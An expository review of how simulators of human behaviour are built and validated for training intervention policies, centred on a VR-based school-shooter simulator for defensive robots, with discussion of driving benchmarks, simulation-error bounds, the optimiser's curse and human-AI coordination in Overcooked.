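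Newer systems also rely on assumptions where data are missing. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulation with large numbers of language-model agents, but its attacker still follows hand-written rules for switching between firing on the spot, firing while walking, running and reloading. The choice of states draws on reports on active shooters by the FBI and a police research organisation. *WhatIf* acknowledges that the time spent in each state is assumed, because the designers had no dataset for it. Virtual-reality logs could supply these durations, but only from participants standing in for real attackers.

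A *Bayesian network* keeps some of the structure of rules but takes its numbers from data. It is a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on a few of the others. A pilot's response to a warning, for example, might depend on altitude and the type of warning. The network can make predictions for combinations of circumstances that never occurred in the records, if the diagram is right about which variables affect each other. But the tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on three others, each with four possible values, needs 64 separate distributions, and many of them may have hardly any data.

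Some simulators model each person with a separate *regression*, an equation that links that person's response to the circumstances. This requires many decisions from each person, both with and without the intervention. Health apps can collect such data over weeks. The school experiment could not, because McClurg allowed each person to take part only once and in a single condition. This means no participant's behaviour with robots can be compared with their own behaviour without them.

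Developers make a *fine-tuned language model* by taking a model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on records of the people it should imitate. It can produce a plausible reply in almost any situation, including ones the records don't cover. But a reply with no basis in the records looks much the same as one that follows them closely.

| Kind of simulator | Data needed | What it can extrapolate to |
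|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Little or none | Any situation a designer writes a rule for, with no evidence that the rule is right |
| Bayesian network | Enough cases for each row of its tables | New combinations of familiar circumstances |
| Regression for each person | Many decisions per person, with and without the intervention | More extreme circumstances, if the fitted relation still holds |
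| Fine-tuned language model | Very large general text, plus records of the people to imitate | Almost any conversation, with no clear sign of where the data end |
| McClurg and Wagner's simulator | Detailed logs from a moderate number of people | New routes and buildings for movement, and new robot positions through a formula |

McClurg and Wagner's simulator combines several of these approaches. It learns movement from data, with few assumptions about the form that movement takes, and draws outcomes from recorded averages and spreads. Its response model is closer to a hand-written rule. The designers assumed that influence fades exponentially with distance, that the robots' effects add up, and that routes stay the same, so only the size of the effects was left to be determined from data. The robots' policy depends on the response model more than on any other part of the simulator, because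 it determines what the robots gain by moving.

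## How fidelity is checked against empirical patterns

A simulator can reproduce one aspect of behaviour and miss another, so researchers compare it with recordings at several levels. They check whether it predicts a person's next move, whether its totals have the right average and spread, and whether events occur in the right places and at the right times. For harder checks, they let the simulator run without correction or compare it with data from outside the study. McClurg and Wagner published figures relevant to every level, but the easier checks cover far more of their simulator than the harder ones.

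### Predicting the next move

In *one-step prediction*, the model receives a person's true position, predicts where that person will go next, and then receives the true position again before its next prediction. The test should use people whose records were not used to fit the model. McClurg and Wagner used *five-fold cross-validation* for this. They shuffled the 60 sessions without a robot, split them into five groups of 12, fitted the movement model to four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Splitting by session matters because one participant's moves resemble each other, so a model fitted to half of a participant's route could score well on the other half but still predict other people's moves poorly.

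The graph neural network predicted the next region more accurately than every simple rule it was compared with (all p < 0.001), including moving at random, heading for the nearest target, continuing in the same direction, and preferring large rooms. Earlier models of shootings used some of these rules, so this is an improvement. But a model can beat crude rules and still be too inaccurate to train a robot.

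Accuracy can also be a misleading score for a program whose behaviour is supposed to vary. Suppose 60 per cent of people turn left at a corridor and 40 per cent turn right. A program that always predicts left is correct 60 per cent of the time. One that picks left and right in the true proportions is correct only 52 per cent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), although it is the better simulator. Scoring a program by the probability it gave to each person's actual move avoids this problem.

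### Averages, spreads and what counts as a match

McClurg and Wagner also used cross-validation to test their nine ways of generating what happens during a visit. For each version, they compared the totals from 600 simulated attacks with those from the 60 sessions. They counted the averages as matching if Welch's t-test gave a p-value above 0.05, and the spreads as matching if Levene's test did. The version that sampled every outcome from the statistics for individual regions averaged 90.4 shots and 31.0 victims, compared with the participants' 93.7 and 33.0, and matched on both.

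However, a p-value above 0.05 is not evidence of a match, because data that do not rule out equality may not rule out a large difference either. In one published result, a version that used statistics for groups of regions produced attacks lasting 309.2 seconds on average instead of 299.5. This 3 per cent error counted as a mismatch because the real sessions all lasted almost exactly five minutes, so even a small difference stood out. In another, from the test with robots present, simulated attackers fired 80.7 shots on average (standard deviation 39.3), while participants fired 92.0 (standard deviation 48.0). This 12 per cent error counted as a match because the number of shots varied so much between participants.

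The rule is also easier to satisfy when the study is small. With ten participants instead of 60, and the same spread, the simulated number of shots could be wrong by more than a third and still count as a match.

An equivalence test, with its margin fixed in advance, is stricter. In its usual form, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin. McClurg and Wagner did not run such a test on the simulator, but their published figures are enough for an approximate calculation. For the shots fired with robots present, the interval is

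$$(92.0 - 80.7) \pm 1.67\sqrt{\frac{48.0^2}{60} + \frac{39.3^2}{600}} \;=\; 11.3 \pm 10.7$$

or about 0.6 to 22 shots. A margin of 10 per cent would be 9.2 shots, so the simulator fails. It would pass only with a margin of about 24 per cent. Like the published test, this calculation treats the 600 simulated attacks as independent of each other and of the participants, which is probably not quite true.

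Failing this test does not prove that the simulator is wrong by more than 10 per cent, because sixty sessions are too few to show that a simulator of such variable behaviour is accurate to within that margin. The interval extends 10.7 shots either side of its centre, so even a simulator with exactly the right average would have failed. An exactly right simulator would need about 230 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, even with unlimited simulated attacks. The test on the number of victims without a robot has the same problem.

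Whether 10 per cent is the right margin depends on how the simulator is used. If one robot strategy prevents 12 victims and another prevents 5, an error of three victims may not change which is better, but it easily could if they prevent 12 and 11.

### Where events happen, and in what combination

Totals can be right when the details are wrong. A simulator might produce the correct number of victims but put them all in the library, and robots trained in it would learn to wait there. To check the locations, McClurg and Wagner used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ. If $p_i$ is the share of real victims in region $i$ and $q_i$ is the simulated share, then

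$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no region in common. Suppose half of the real victims are in the cafeteria and half in the library. A simulator that puts 75 per cent in the cafeteria and 25 per cent in the library has a divergence of 0.049. With a split of 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.147.

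The other measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which shows how consistently one quantity rises with another. It uses only their order. Take five visits lasting 3, 5, 8, 12 and 40 seconds, with 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4 shots. The visits rank 1 to 5 by length and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 by shots. If $d$ is the difference between a visit's two ranks and $n$ is the number of visits, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

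A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. The 40-second visit counts only as the longest, so one extreme value can't dominate the result.

| Version | Mean shots | Mean victims | Divergence: time, shots, victims | Correlation of stay with shots | Correlation of stay with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 93.7 | 33.0 | – | 0.515 | 0.492 |
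| Sampling, whole-building statistics | 92.5 | 26.8 | 0.379, 0.637, 0.689 | 0.019 | −0.004 |
| Sampling, region statistics | 90.4 | 31.0 | 0.020, 0.079, 0.180 | 0.490 | 0.466 |
| Coupling, region statistics | 90.0 | 30.0 | 0.019, 0.102, 0.187 | 0.664 | 0.530 |

Sampling from whole-building statistics gives almost the right average number of shots, closer than either of the region versions in the table, so it would look like the better method if that average were the only check. But it distributes the shots wrongly across the school, and its long visits involve no more shooting than its short ones.

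Sampling from region statistics is the best version overall, with correlations only 0.025 and 0.026 too low. The locations of victims fit less well than those of time and shots, which is unfortunate because the robots are meant to prevent victims. McClurg and Wagner don't state the base of their logarithm, so their divergences are better for ranking versions than for judging whether 0.180 is small. The divergence between two halves of the participants would show how much of the mismatch is ordinary variation between people.

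The researchers switched to the coupling version for the robot tests, which they found comparable. But it is a little worse on most of these measures, and it exaggerates the link between long visits and shooting. That could matter because the simulated robots work partly by making visits longer.

The paper describes the correlations as temporal fidelity, but they don't measure when events happen during the attack. If most real victims were shot in the first minute and most simulated ones in the last, the correlations could still agree. A robot that takes a minute to arrive would be nearly useless in the first case but valuable in the second. Comparing victim counts minute by minute would reveal this mismatch, and the twice-a-second logs contain the data needed.

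### Checking the effect of the robots

McClurg and Wagner tested the response model by simulating the 60 sessions with robots twice, once with the term for the robots' influence and once without it.

| | Visits | Duration (seconds) | Shots | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants facing robots | 29.2 | 299.6 | 92.0 | 21.8 |
| Simulator without the robot term | 29.2 | 230.7 | 67.8 | 22.0 |
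| Simulator with the robot term | 29.2 | 307.3 | 80.7 | 20.9 |

With the term included, the simulated duration and number of shots match the data better, so it captures something real about how robots slowed the participants. But the number of victims matches with or without the term, and the average is slightly closer without it. That match is therefore not evidence for the simulated effect on victims.

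The likely explanation is in the column of visits, where the simulated average of 29.2 and its standard deviation are identical to the participants'. In the test without robots, all nine versions also matched the participants' 38.6 visits exactly. A simulator that chose its own routes would be very unlikely to do this, so the program appears to have followed each participant's recorded sequence of regions and generated only what happened inside them. Participants who faced robots visited fewer regions, so most of the robots' benefit was already in the input. At the simulator's usual rate of about 0.78 victims per visit, 29.2 visits produce 22.7 victims.

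A stronger test would be to predict the effect of a robot whose sessions were not used in the fitting. For instance, the team could estimate the term from the sessions with a passive robot and smoke, then predict the number of victims when the robot is aggressive. Health researchers can run a similar test when a randomised trial has measured an intervention's effect.

### Letting the simulator run freely

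In a *free-running simulation*, each step starts from the program's own earlier output instead of recorded data, so small errors can accumulate. If a simulated attacker makes one choice the real person didn't, every later choice starts from a situation that person was never in. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports this in a traffic simulator. After eight seconds, the simulated road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as those in the recordings, and the gap had grown over the run.

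Policies train in free-running simulations, so fidelity at this level matters more than one-step accuracy. The school simulator's free-running results come from a comparison of robot strategies, not a fidelity test, but they include a baseline without robots. That baseline averages 31.15 victims with a standard deviation of 11.26, compared with 33.0 and 15.5 for participants. The average is close, but the simulated attacks vary too little, so robots that train in this simulator will rarely encounter the worst ones. If both sets of totals roughly follow a bell curve, about 4% of participants would exceed 60 victims, compared with about 0.5% of simulated attackers.

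Chance is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all samples of 60 attacks drawn from a bell curve with the simulator's spread would have standard deviations between 9.2 and 13.3, well below 15.5. This is a simple form of *posterior predictive check*, a Bayesian method in which the modeller generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model and checks whether the real one would be unusual among them. The full method also varies the model's parameters across the values the data leave plausible. Such checks can find faults only in the features the modeller chooses to compare, and they tend to understate misfit because the modeller uses the same data to fit and test the model.

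The spread had looked right in the earlier tests, at 15.1 to 15.7 for the two region versions in the table. The recorded routes probably helped by preserving the differences between participants who visited many regions and those who visited few. It probably also helped that the simulated attacks had no five-minute limit, so their lengths varied by more than 100 seconds. A free-running attack has neither source of variation. Because the simulated attacker has no lasting traits, its good and bad visits also tend to cancel out.

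One result from a free-running simulation, with no recorded routes to follow, is more encouraging. When simulated robots stayed on their own floors and pursued the attacker, the average number of victims fell by 33.4 per cent, to 20.75. In the virtual-reality sessions with one robot on each floor, it fell by about 34 per cent, to 21.8. However, the simulated strategy was not quite what the robots did in the experiment, and the simulator's robot term came from these same sessions.

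### Comparison with real attacks

None of these checks can detect a difference between participants and real attackers. To look for one, McClurg and Wagner took the routes of five school shooters from public case reports, coded them by hand as sequences of regions, and tested the movement model on them. The model predicted the next region better than every simple rule, with p-values below 0.05. The buildings were new to the model, so the result is good evidence that it learned something more general than the layout of one school.

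The test is also narrow. Five cases can't represent the range of attackers, and attacks with a publicly documented route may differ from the rest. None of the five attackers faced a robot, and the test compared only their one-step movements, not how long they stayed in each region or how many people they shot there.

### Patterns, classifiers and human judges

Ecologists developed *pattern-oriented modelling* to check simulations of animal populations against several observed patterns at once. Almost any model can reproduce one pattern with enough adjustment, but a model with the wrong mechanisms is less likely to reproduce four or five at different scales. In traffic research, *REARL* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulated motorway by checking the distribution of speeds, the spacing between vehicles, the time gap to the vehicle in front and the rate of lane changes. It describes this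 as a broader but still bounded assessment. Patterns that tend to occur together provide less evidence than the same number of independent patterns, and all of them may have been observed without the intervention.

Researchers can also train a classifier to tell simulated records from real ones. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are alike in every way it could detect. This test can reveal differences nobody thought to measure. In the school simulator, tests of averages and spreads don't detect that the records are skewed while the curves are symmetric, but a classifier with enough individual visits would probably find the difference. The result depends heavily on the classifier. A weak one, or one trained on only 60 real sessions, may miss serious errors. A strong one may tell the sets apart by a harmless difference, such as how the two programs round their numbers.

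Human judges can assess a simulator without a statistical model, but only on what they can see. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 autonomous-driving specialists rated computer-generated scenes from 60 situations, and the new system averaged 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 on each of four qualities, including physical plausibility. Such ratings are better evidence of whether a scene looks right than of whether its drivers behave as people would.

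The limits are clearer in a simulator made for training interventions. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, simulates drivers who become distracted and an in-car system that learns when to alert them. A distracted simulated driver repeats the last action until attention returns. The team asked 500 licensed American drivers to watch eight short clips, one for each combination of two levels of caution and four levels of distraction, and to rate how distracted the driver seemed on a scale from 1 to 4.

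| Chance of becoming distracted at each step | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, less cautious driver | 2.07 | 1.50 | 3.01 | 3.37 |
| Rating, more cautious driver | 1.67 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that perceived distraction increases with the setting. It did increase between the lowest and highest settings, but not at each step. The less cautious driver seemed more attentive at 0.2 than at 0, and the more cautious one seemed no more distracted at 0.6 than at 0.2. Viewers saw only one clip for each combination, so one strange manoeuvre could change the rating. One of the cautious drivers received some of the worst ratings for risk, apparently because of how it changed lanes.

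The alert system needs to learn how drivers respond to alerts, but the viewers did not judge this. In the simulator, an alert lowers the chance of becoming distracted by an amount $\gamma$ and raises the chance of recovering by the same amount, for a fixed number of steps. For the more receptive driver, $\gamma$ is 1, so an alert ends any distraction immediately and prevents another while its effect lasts. This response is a designer's assumption, and realistic clips of distracted driving can't confirm it.

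### The Waymo realism score

The best-known shared test of simulated human behaviour comes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each traffic scene happens only once, so there is one real outcome to compare with many possible ones. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds (Waymo, *Sim Agents*). The scoring program measures how probable the real outcome is according to those versions. For example, if a fifth of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.2. The program does this for ten features of motion, interaction and position on the road, and the score is a weighted average of the results.

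The scale runs from 0 to 1, but no simulator can be expected to reach 1. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the recorded traffic itself scored 0.8330, while vehicles that simply kept their speed and direction scored 0.3985. The highest score reported in *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) is 0.7865, for the paper's own system, which is about 89 per cent of the way from the constant-motion score to that of the recordings. Five rival systems are within 0.002 of it. A simulator with hand-written rules can also do fairly well. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for one under the slightly different 2024 scoring. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

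Small differences at the top of the leaderboard may not mean much. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and that the scoring ignores when events happen. In 5,000 recorded scenes of ordinary driving, 4.2 per cent of the paths included a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road, and nearly all of the collisions must be labelling mistakes. Cornelisse scored an imaginary driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. Its score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes the same problem in a scene where a recording error makes a vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road, so models that crash there can score higher.

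Developers have also begun to train simulators on the realism score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward for its simulated road users, but the score is no longer an independent check on a simulator trained to raise it. A higher score also does not guarantee better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than another that scored 0.725.

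An average over all traffic can also hide errors in the few road users that influence the self-driving car. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) scored these road users separately and found that a simulator could do well on the whole scene but badly on them, or the reverse.

For training interventions, the most important gap is that the Waymo test does not measure how other road users react to the self-driving car. The simulator controls the car as well as everyone around it, so it can coordinate them all. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) let the simulator control only the other road users, and in 2,636 scenes made the car depart from its recorded path, for example by turning another way or slowing down. The winner of Waymo's 2025 contest, retrained on the data for this test, averaged 0.0099 collisions with the car per scene when it controlled everything, and 0.1407 when it controlled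 only the other road users. Replaying the recorded traffic gave 0.9829, so the simulated drivers did react, but much less reliably than one would conclude from the 0.0099 figure. The new paths were chosen to cause conflicts, so the collision rate in ordinary traffic would be lower.

The ranking also changed. One model imitated recorded drivers more closely than its predecessor but had slightly more collisions when the car left its recorded path.

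Even this test can't establish that simulated drivers react as people would. The car never drove the altered paths, so there is no recording of how the drivers around it would have responded. The benchmark instead counts collisions, wrong-way driving and physically impossible manoeuvres, which shows whether the simulated drivers react competently. Real drivers might react worse, or in ways these measures don't cover, and finding out would require recordings of people who had encountered the new behaviour.

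## How policy learning exploits and amplifies simulator errors

Training a policy tests a simulator harder than most fidelity checks do, because the checks mainly cover situations that occur in the recordings, while a learning algorithm tries many others. The algorithm keeps whatever actions earn a high reward, including those that earn it only because the simulator is wrong.

### The policy for the school robots

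McClurg and Wagner (2026) tried several hand-written rules for the two robots before training a policy. They describe this in *Learning Event-Based Shooter Models from Virtual Reality Experiments*, a version of their simulator paper with a different title. Each average below comes from 600 simulated attacks.

| Strategy | Mean victims | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No robots | 31.15 | – |
| Go to regions where robots had little effect | 28.14 | −9.7% |
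| Stay at the starting position | 25.99 | −16.6% |
| Go to regions where robots had a large effect | 25.05 | −19.6% |
| Pursue the attacker, each robot on its own floor | 20.75 | −33.4% |
| Learned policy | 19.34 | −37.9% |
| Pursue the attacker, changing floors if necessary | 17.58 | −43.6% |

To learn the policy, McClurg and Wagner used a *Double Deep Q-Network*. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts well afterwards. The network estimates a Q-value for every available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. One policy controlled both robots. For each possible move, the network received the distance from the robot to the attacker after that move. It had no information about where the students were or which way the attacker was heading. After each completed move, the reward was

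$$r = -\alpha\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the robots' distances from the attacker on the graph and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant.

Distance is a reasonable proxy for harm, because nearby robots slow the simulated attacker and reduce the number of victims, but a smaller total distance doesn't always mean less harm. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a robot's influence halves with each region of distance. If one robot is with the attacker and the other is nine regions away, the distances add up to 9 and the combined influence is about 1. If both are four regions away, the distances add up to 8, which earns a better reward, but the combined influence is only 0.125. The reward is also the same whether a robot reaches the attacker in a crowded cafeteria or an empty corridor.

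A reward based on the number of victims would match the purpose better, but training would then depend heavily on the response model, the least tested part of the simulator. With distance as the reward, the response model affects training mainly through how long the attacker stays in each region, though it still determines the victim counts in the table.

The learned policy did worse than the simple rule of going to the attacker, by 1.76 victims. With 600 attacks for each, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the simulated attacks. Either the network didn't quite learn to pursue, or it kept the robots close in a way that prevented fewer victims. McClurg and Wagner present the result as evidence that stable learning is possible in the simulator, and suggest that further gains will require policies that do more than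 react. The aggressive robots in McClurg's experiment already did a little more than react, since they headed for where the attacker was predicted to be in five seconds.

The rule with the highest score in the table also goes furthest beyond the data. It assumes that the effects of two robots add up, which the experiment never tested. Letting the robots change floors prevented a further 3.2 victims, nearly a quarter of the rule's total benefit, but this gain depends on that assumption. Some of the gain may be real, since two robots produce more smoke and can follow an attacker upstairs.

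McClurg and Wagner said the next step was to test the learned policy in virtual reality, but nobody appears to have published such a test since.

### How one-step errors accumulate

The *simulation lemma*, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, limits how much a policy's value can differ between a simulator and reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, a policy's value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

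Let $V(s)$ be the policy's real value from state $s$, $R(s)$ its expected immediate reward, and $P(s'|s)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. A hat marks the simulator's version of each. Suppose that in every state the simulated reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the simulator assigns at most a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states. A value is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, so

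$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \bigl[R(s) - \hat R(s)\bigr] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\bigr] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s) \bigl[V(s') - \hat V(s')\bigr]$$

The first term is at most $\varepsilon$. In the middle term, misplacing a share $\delta$ of the probability can change the average of $V$ by at most $\delta$ times its range, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two values in any state. Therefore

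$$\Delta \le \varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr have an extra 2 in the denominator of the last fraction because they add up the differences in probability over all next states. This counts any misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

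Suppose the rewards are exactly right and 2 per cent of the probability is misplaced at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.02 / 0.01^2 = 198$. This is uninformative, because both values lie between 0 and 100 and so cannot differ by more than 100.

Part of the problem is the proof, which allows another 2 per cent of the probability to go astray at every step without limit. After 50 steps, it has in effect misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives the smallest bound that holds in every case:

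$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Misplaced probability | Maximum value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

An error of 66.4 can occur. Suppose that a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the simulator wrongly includes a 2 per cent chance per step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy is worth 100 in reality and only 33.6 in the simulator.

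A large bound means that a small one-step error is not enough to guarantee a small error in value. The policy may still be good, and even its simulated value may be accurate if the misplaced probability falls on states of nearly equal value or if errors in opposite directions cancel out. The guarantee is weaker for a policy chosen because it is best in the simulator. Its real value can fall short of the best possible by up to $2\Delta$, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

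The lemma also requires $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to hold in every state the policy could reach. A test on held-out recordings measures the average error over states people visited under the old conditions. A simulator could be 99 per cent accurate on those states and badly wrong about a new one, such as two robots in one room, so putting a test score into the formula does not give a guarantee.

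### Why the search finds the errors

*Model exploitation* occurs when a learned policy gains reward from errors in the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) describes how the policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to obtain high returns that the real environment doesn't provide. An agent that learns in the real world would try such an action, get a poor result and stop. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that an agent confined to a learned model has no such correction. The paper is mainly concerned with errors that make a worse policy rank above a better one. An error that lowers every policy's score by the same amount doesn't change which policy is chosen.

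Ordinary noise in a simulator, even without a major flaw, is enough to make the best-scoring policy look better than it is. Suppose a team compares several policies that would each prevent 10 people from becoming victims, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate for any one policy is right on average, but the highest of the estimates will on average be above 10.

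| Policies compared | Average of the highest estimate | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |

This is the *optimiser's curse*. The policy with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was favourable, so its real performance will usually fall below the estimate. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the choice may still be sound. If the real values also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 around 10, the best of 100 policies would have an estimate of about 17.1 and a real value of about 13.5, which is well below the estimate but much better than picking at random.

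Picking the policy with the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 50 familiar policies would each keep 10 people from becoming victims, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Another 50 unusual policies would each protect only 8 people, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. On average, the highest estimate is 12.2 among the familiar policies and 17.0 among the unusual ones. The team will therefore nearly always choose an unusual policy and protect two fewer people than it could have.

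Running more simulated attacks would reduce sampling error but not errors in the simulator itself, such as a wrong estimate of what smoke does. With 600 attacks, the averages for the school robots have a standard error of about 0.4 victims, and 60,000 attacks would cut this to 0.04. The comparison of regions in the school experiment may contain an error that more attacks would not reduce. McClurg and Wagner defined high-impact regions as those where the recorded victim rate responded most to robots, then scored the strategy in a simulator fitted to the same recordings. Some of those regions may have had a large recorded effect by luck. Robots that went there prevented only 0.9 more victims than robots that stayed put, and this advantage could well disappear with new participants.

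The same bias occurs inside the learning algorithm. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 each but vary widely. After a few tries, some of those actions will have given high rewards by chance, so the agent may choose to enter. Standard Q-learning is prone to this because it updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the next actions. A Double Deep Q-Network reduces the problem by choosing the next action with one network and taking its value from another, whose errors are partly different. But both networks learn from the same simulator, so this can't remove the simulator's own errors.

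A more direct check is to score the finished policy on data that was not used to train it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that evaluation on the training data overstates a policy's value, and that correcting only the statistical model behind the estimate is not enough, because the policy has already been selected for favourable noise in that data. The paper's solution is to relearn the policy on part of the data and evaluate it on the rest. This measures how well the learning procedure works, which differs slightly from the value of one finished policy. For the school robots, the team could train a policy in a simulator fitted to half of the participants and score it in one fitted to the other half. This would reveal apparent gains that come from chance patterns in the sample, but not those that come from a mistaken formula shared by both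 simulators.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the problem earlier, when the policy is chosen. According to the paper, the winner's curse is much worse for complex policies that tailor actions to individuals, because there are so many to choose from. Its method gives up some of the estimated benefit to get stronger statistical evidence that the new policy beats the existing one. This tends to favour policies that resemble the existing one.

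### Overcooked and the wrong partner

Much of the experimental evidence on policies trained with a wrong model of people comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents by *self-play*, with copies of themselves as partners, and others in a population of similar agents. These agents did very well together, but much worse when paired with a model that imitated human players.

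The self-play agents had learned conventions that people don't follow. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot. In another kitchen, the convention was for everyone to circulate in one direction, and the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then trained an agent with a partner model fitted to recordings of people. They split about 16 recorded games per kitchen into two sets, and used one to build a model for training and the other to build a model for testing. The agent did far better with the test model than the self-play agents did. In a study of 60 people, each paired with one type of agent, it scored higher than the other agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage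 was smaller than in simulation, which Carroll and colleagues suspect is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits and the test model could not.

A modest error in the partner model can make a planning algorithm fail. One planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the training model and played with the test model, even though both models came from the same pool of players. In one loop, each of the planner's steps would have made sense if the partner had acted as the training model predicted, but the partner never did.

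Wrongly assuming that the other player is optimal does less harm in a competitive game than in a cooperative one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 and gets 1. The protection in the competitive game comes from planning for the worst the opponent could do. The school robots also face an opponent, the attacker, but McClurg and Wagner's policy was trained against typical behaviour, so an attacker who behaves differently could do better against it.

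Carroll and colleagues also considered whether their human model may have helped only because it was erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to test whether variety could replace human data. Later work partly supports the idea. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that an earlier team found self-play across many generated kitchens was enough to produce agents that worked well with people. Zhang and colleagues varied the partners as well. They trained a population of agents on many kitchens, kept early and half-trained versions as less skilled partners, and trained a final agent with all of them. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens new to this agent, it scored higher than five alternatives, four of which had trained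 on those kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable.

However, the training partners have to vary in the behaviour that matters. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners differed in skill and habits but all pursued the highest score. Paired with a person who preferred to make tomato soup, it added onions and ruined the order. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that training with a range of deliberately imperfect partners helped in a study with 40 people, but agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents. A designer who doesn't know how people will differ from the training partners can't be sure of having varied the right things.

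### Remedies and their costs

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of the gap into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. The school policy has a potential problem in each. The simulated robots know exactly where the attacker is, they move without faults, the attacker's response is partly assumed, and the reward is based on distance instead of harm. Fixing one problem does little for the others. For example, better data on the attacker's response would not correct the reward.

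*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in a simulator whose parameters change from one episode to the next. The aim is to maximise the average of $J_\theta(\pi)$, the value of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\theta$, over a range of $\theta$ that the designer chooses. This discourages strategies that work under only one parameter setting. But if the range is too narrow, it may exclude the real conditions, and if it is too wide, the policy may give up performance to cope with conditions that never occur. Randomising the parameters also can't add a reaction that the simulator lacks, such as an attacker turning round when a robot blocks a door.

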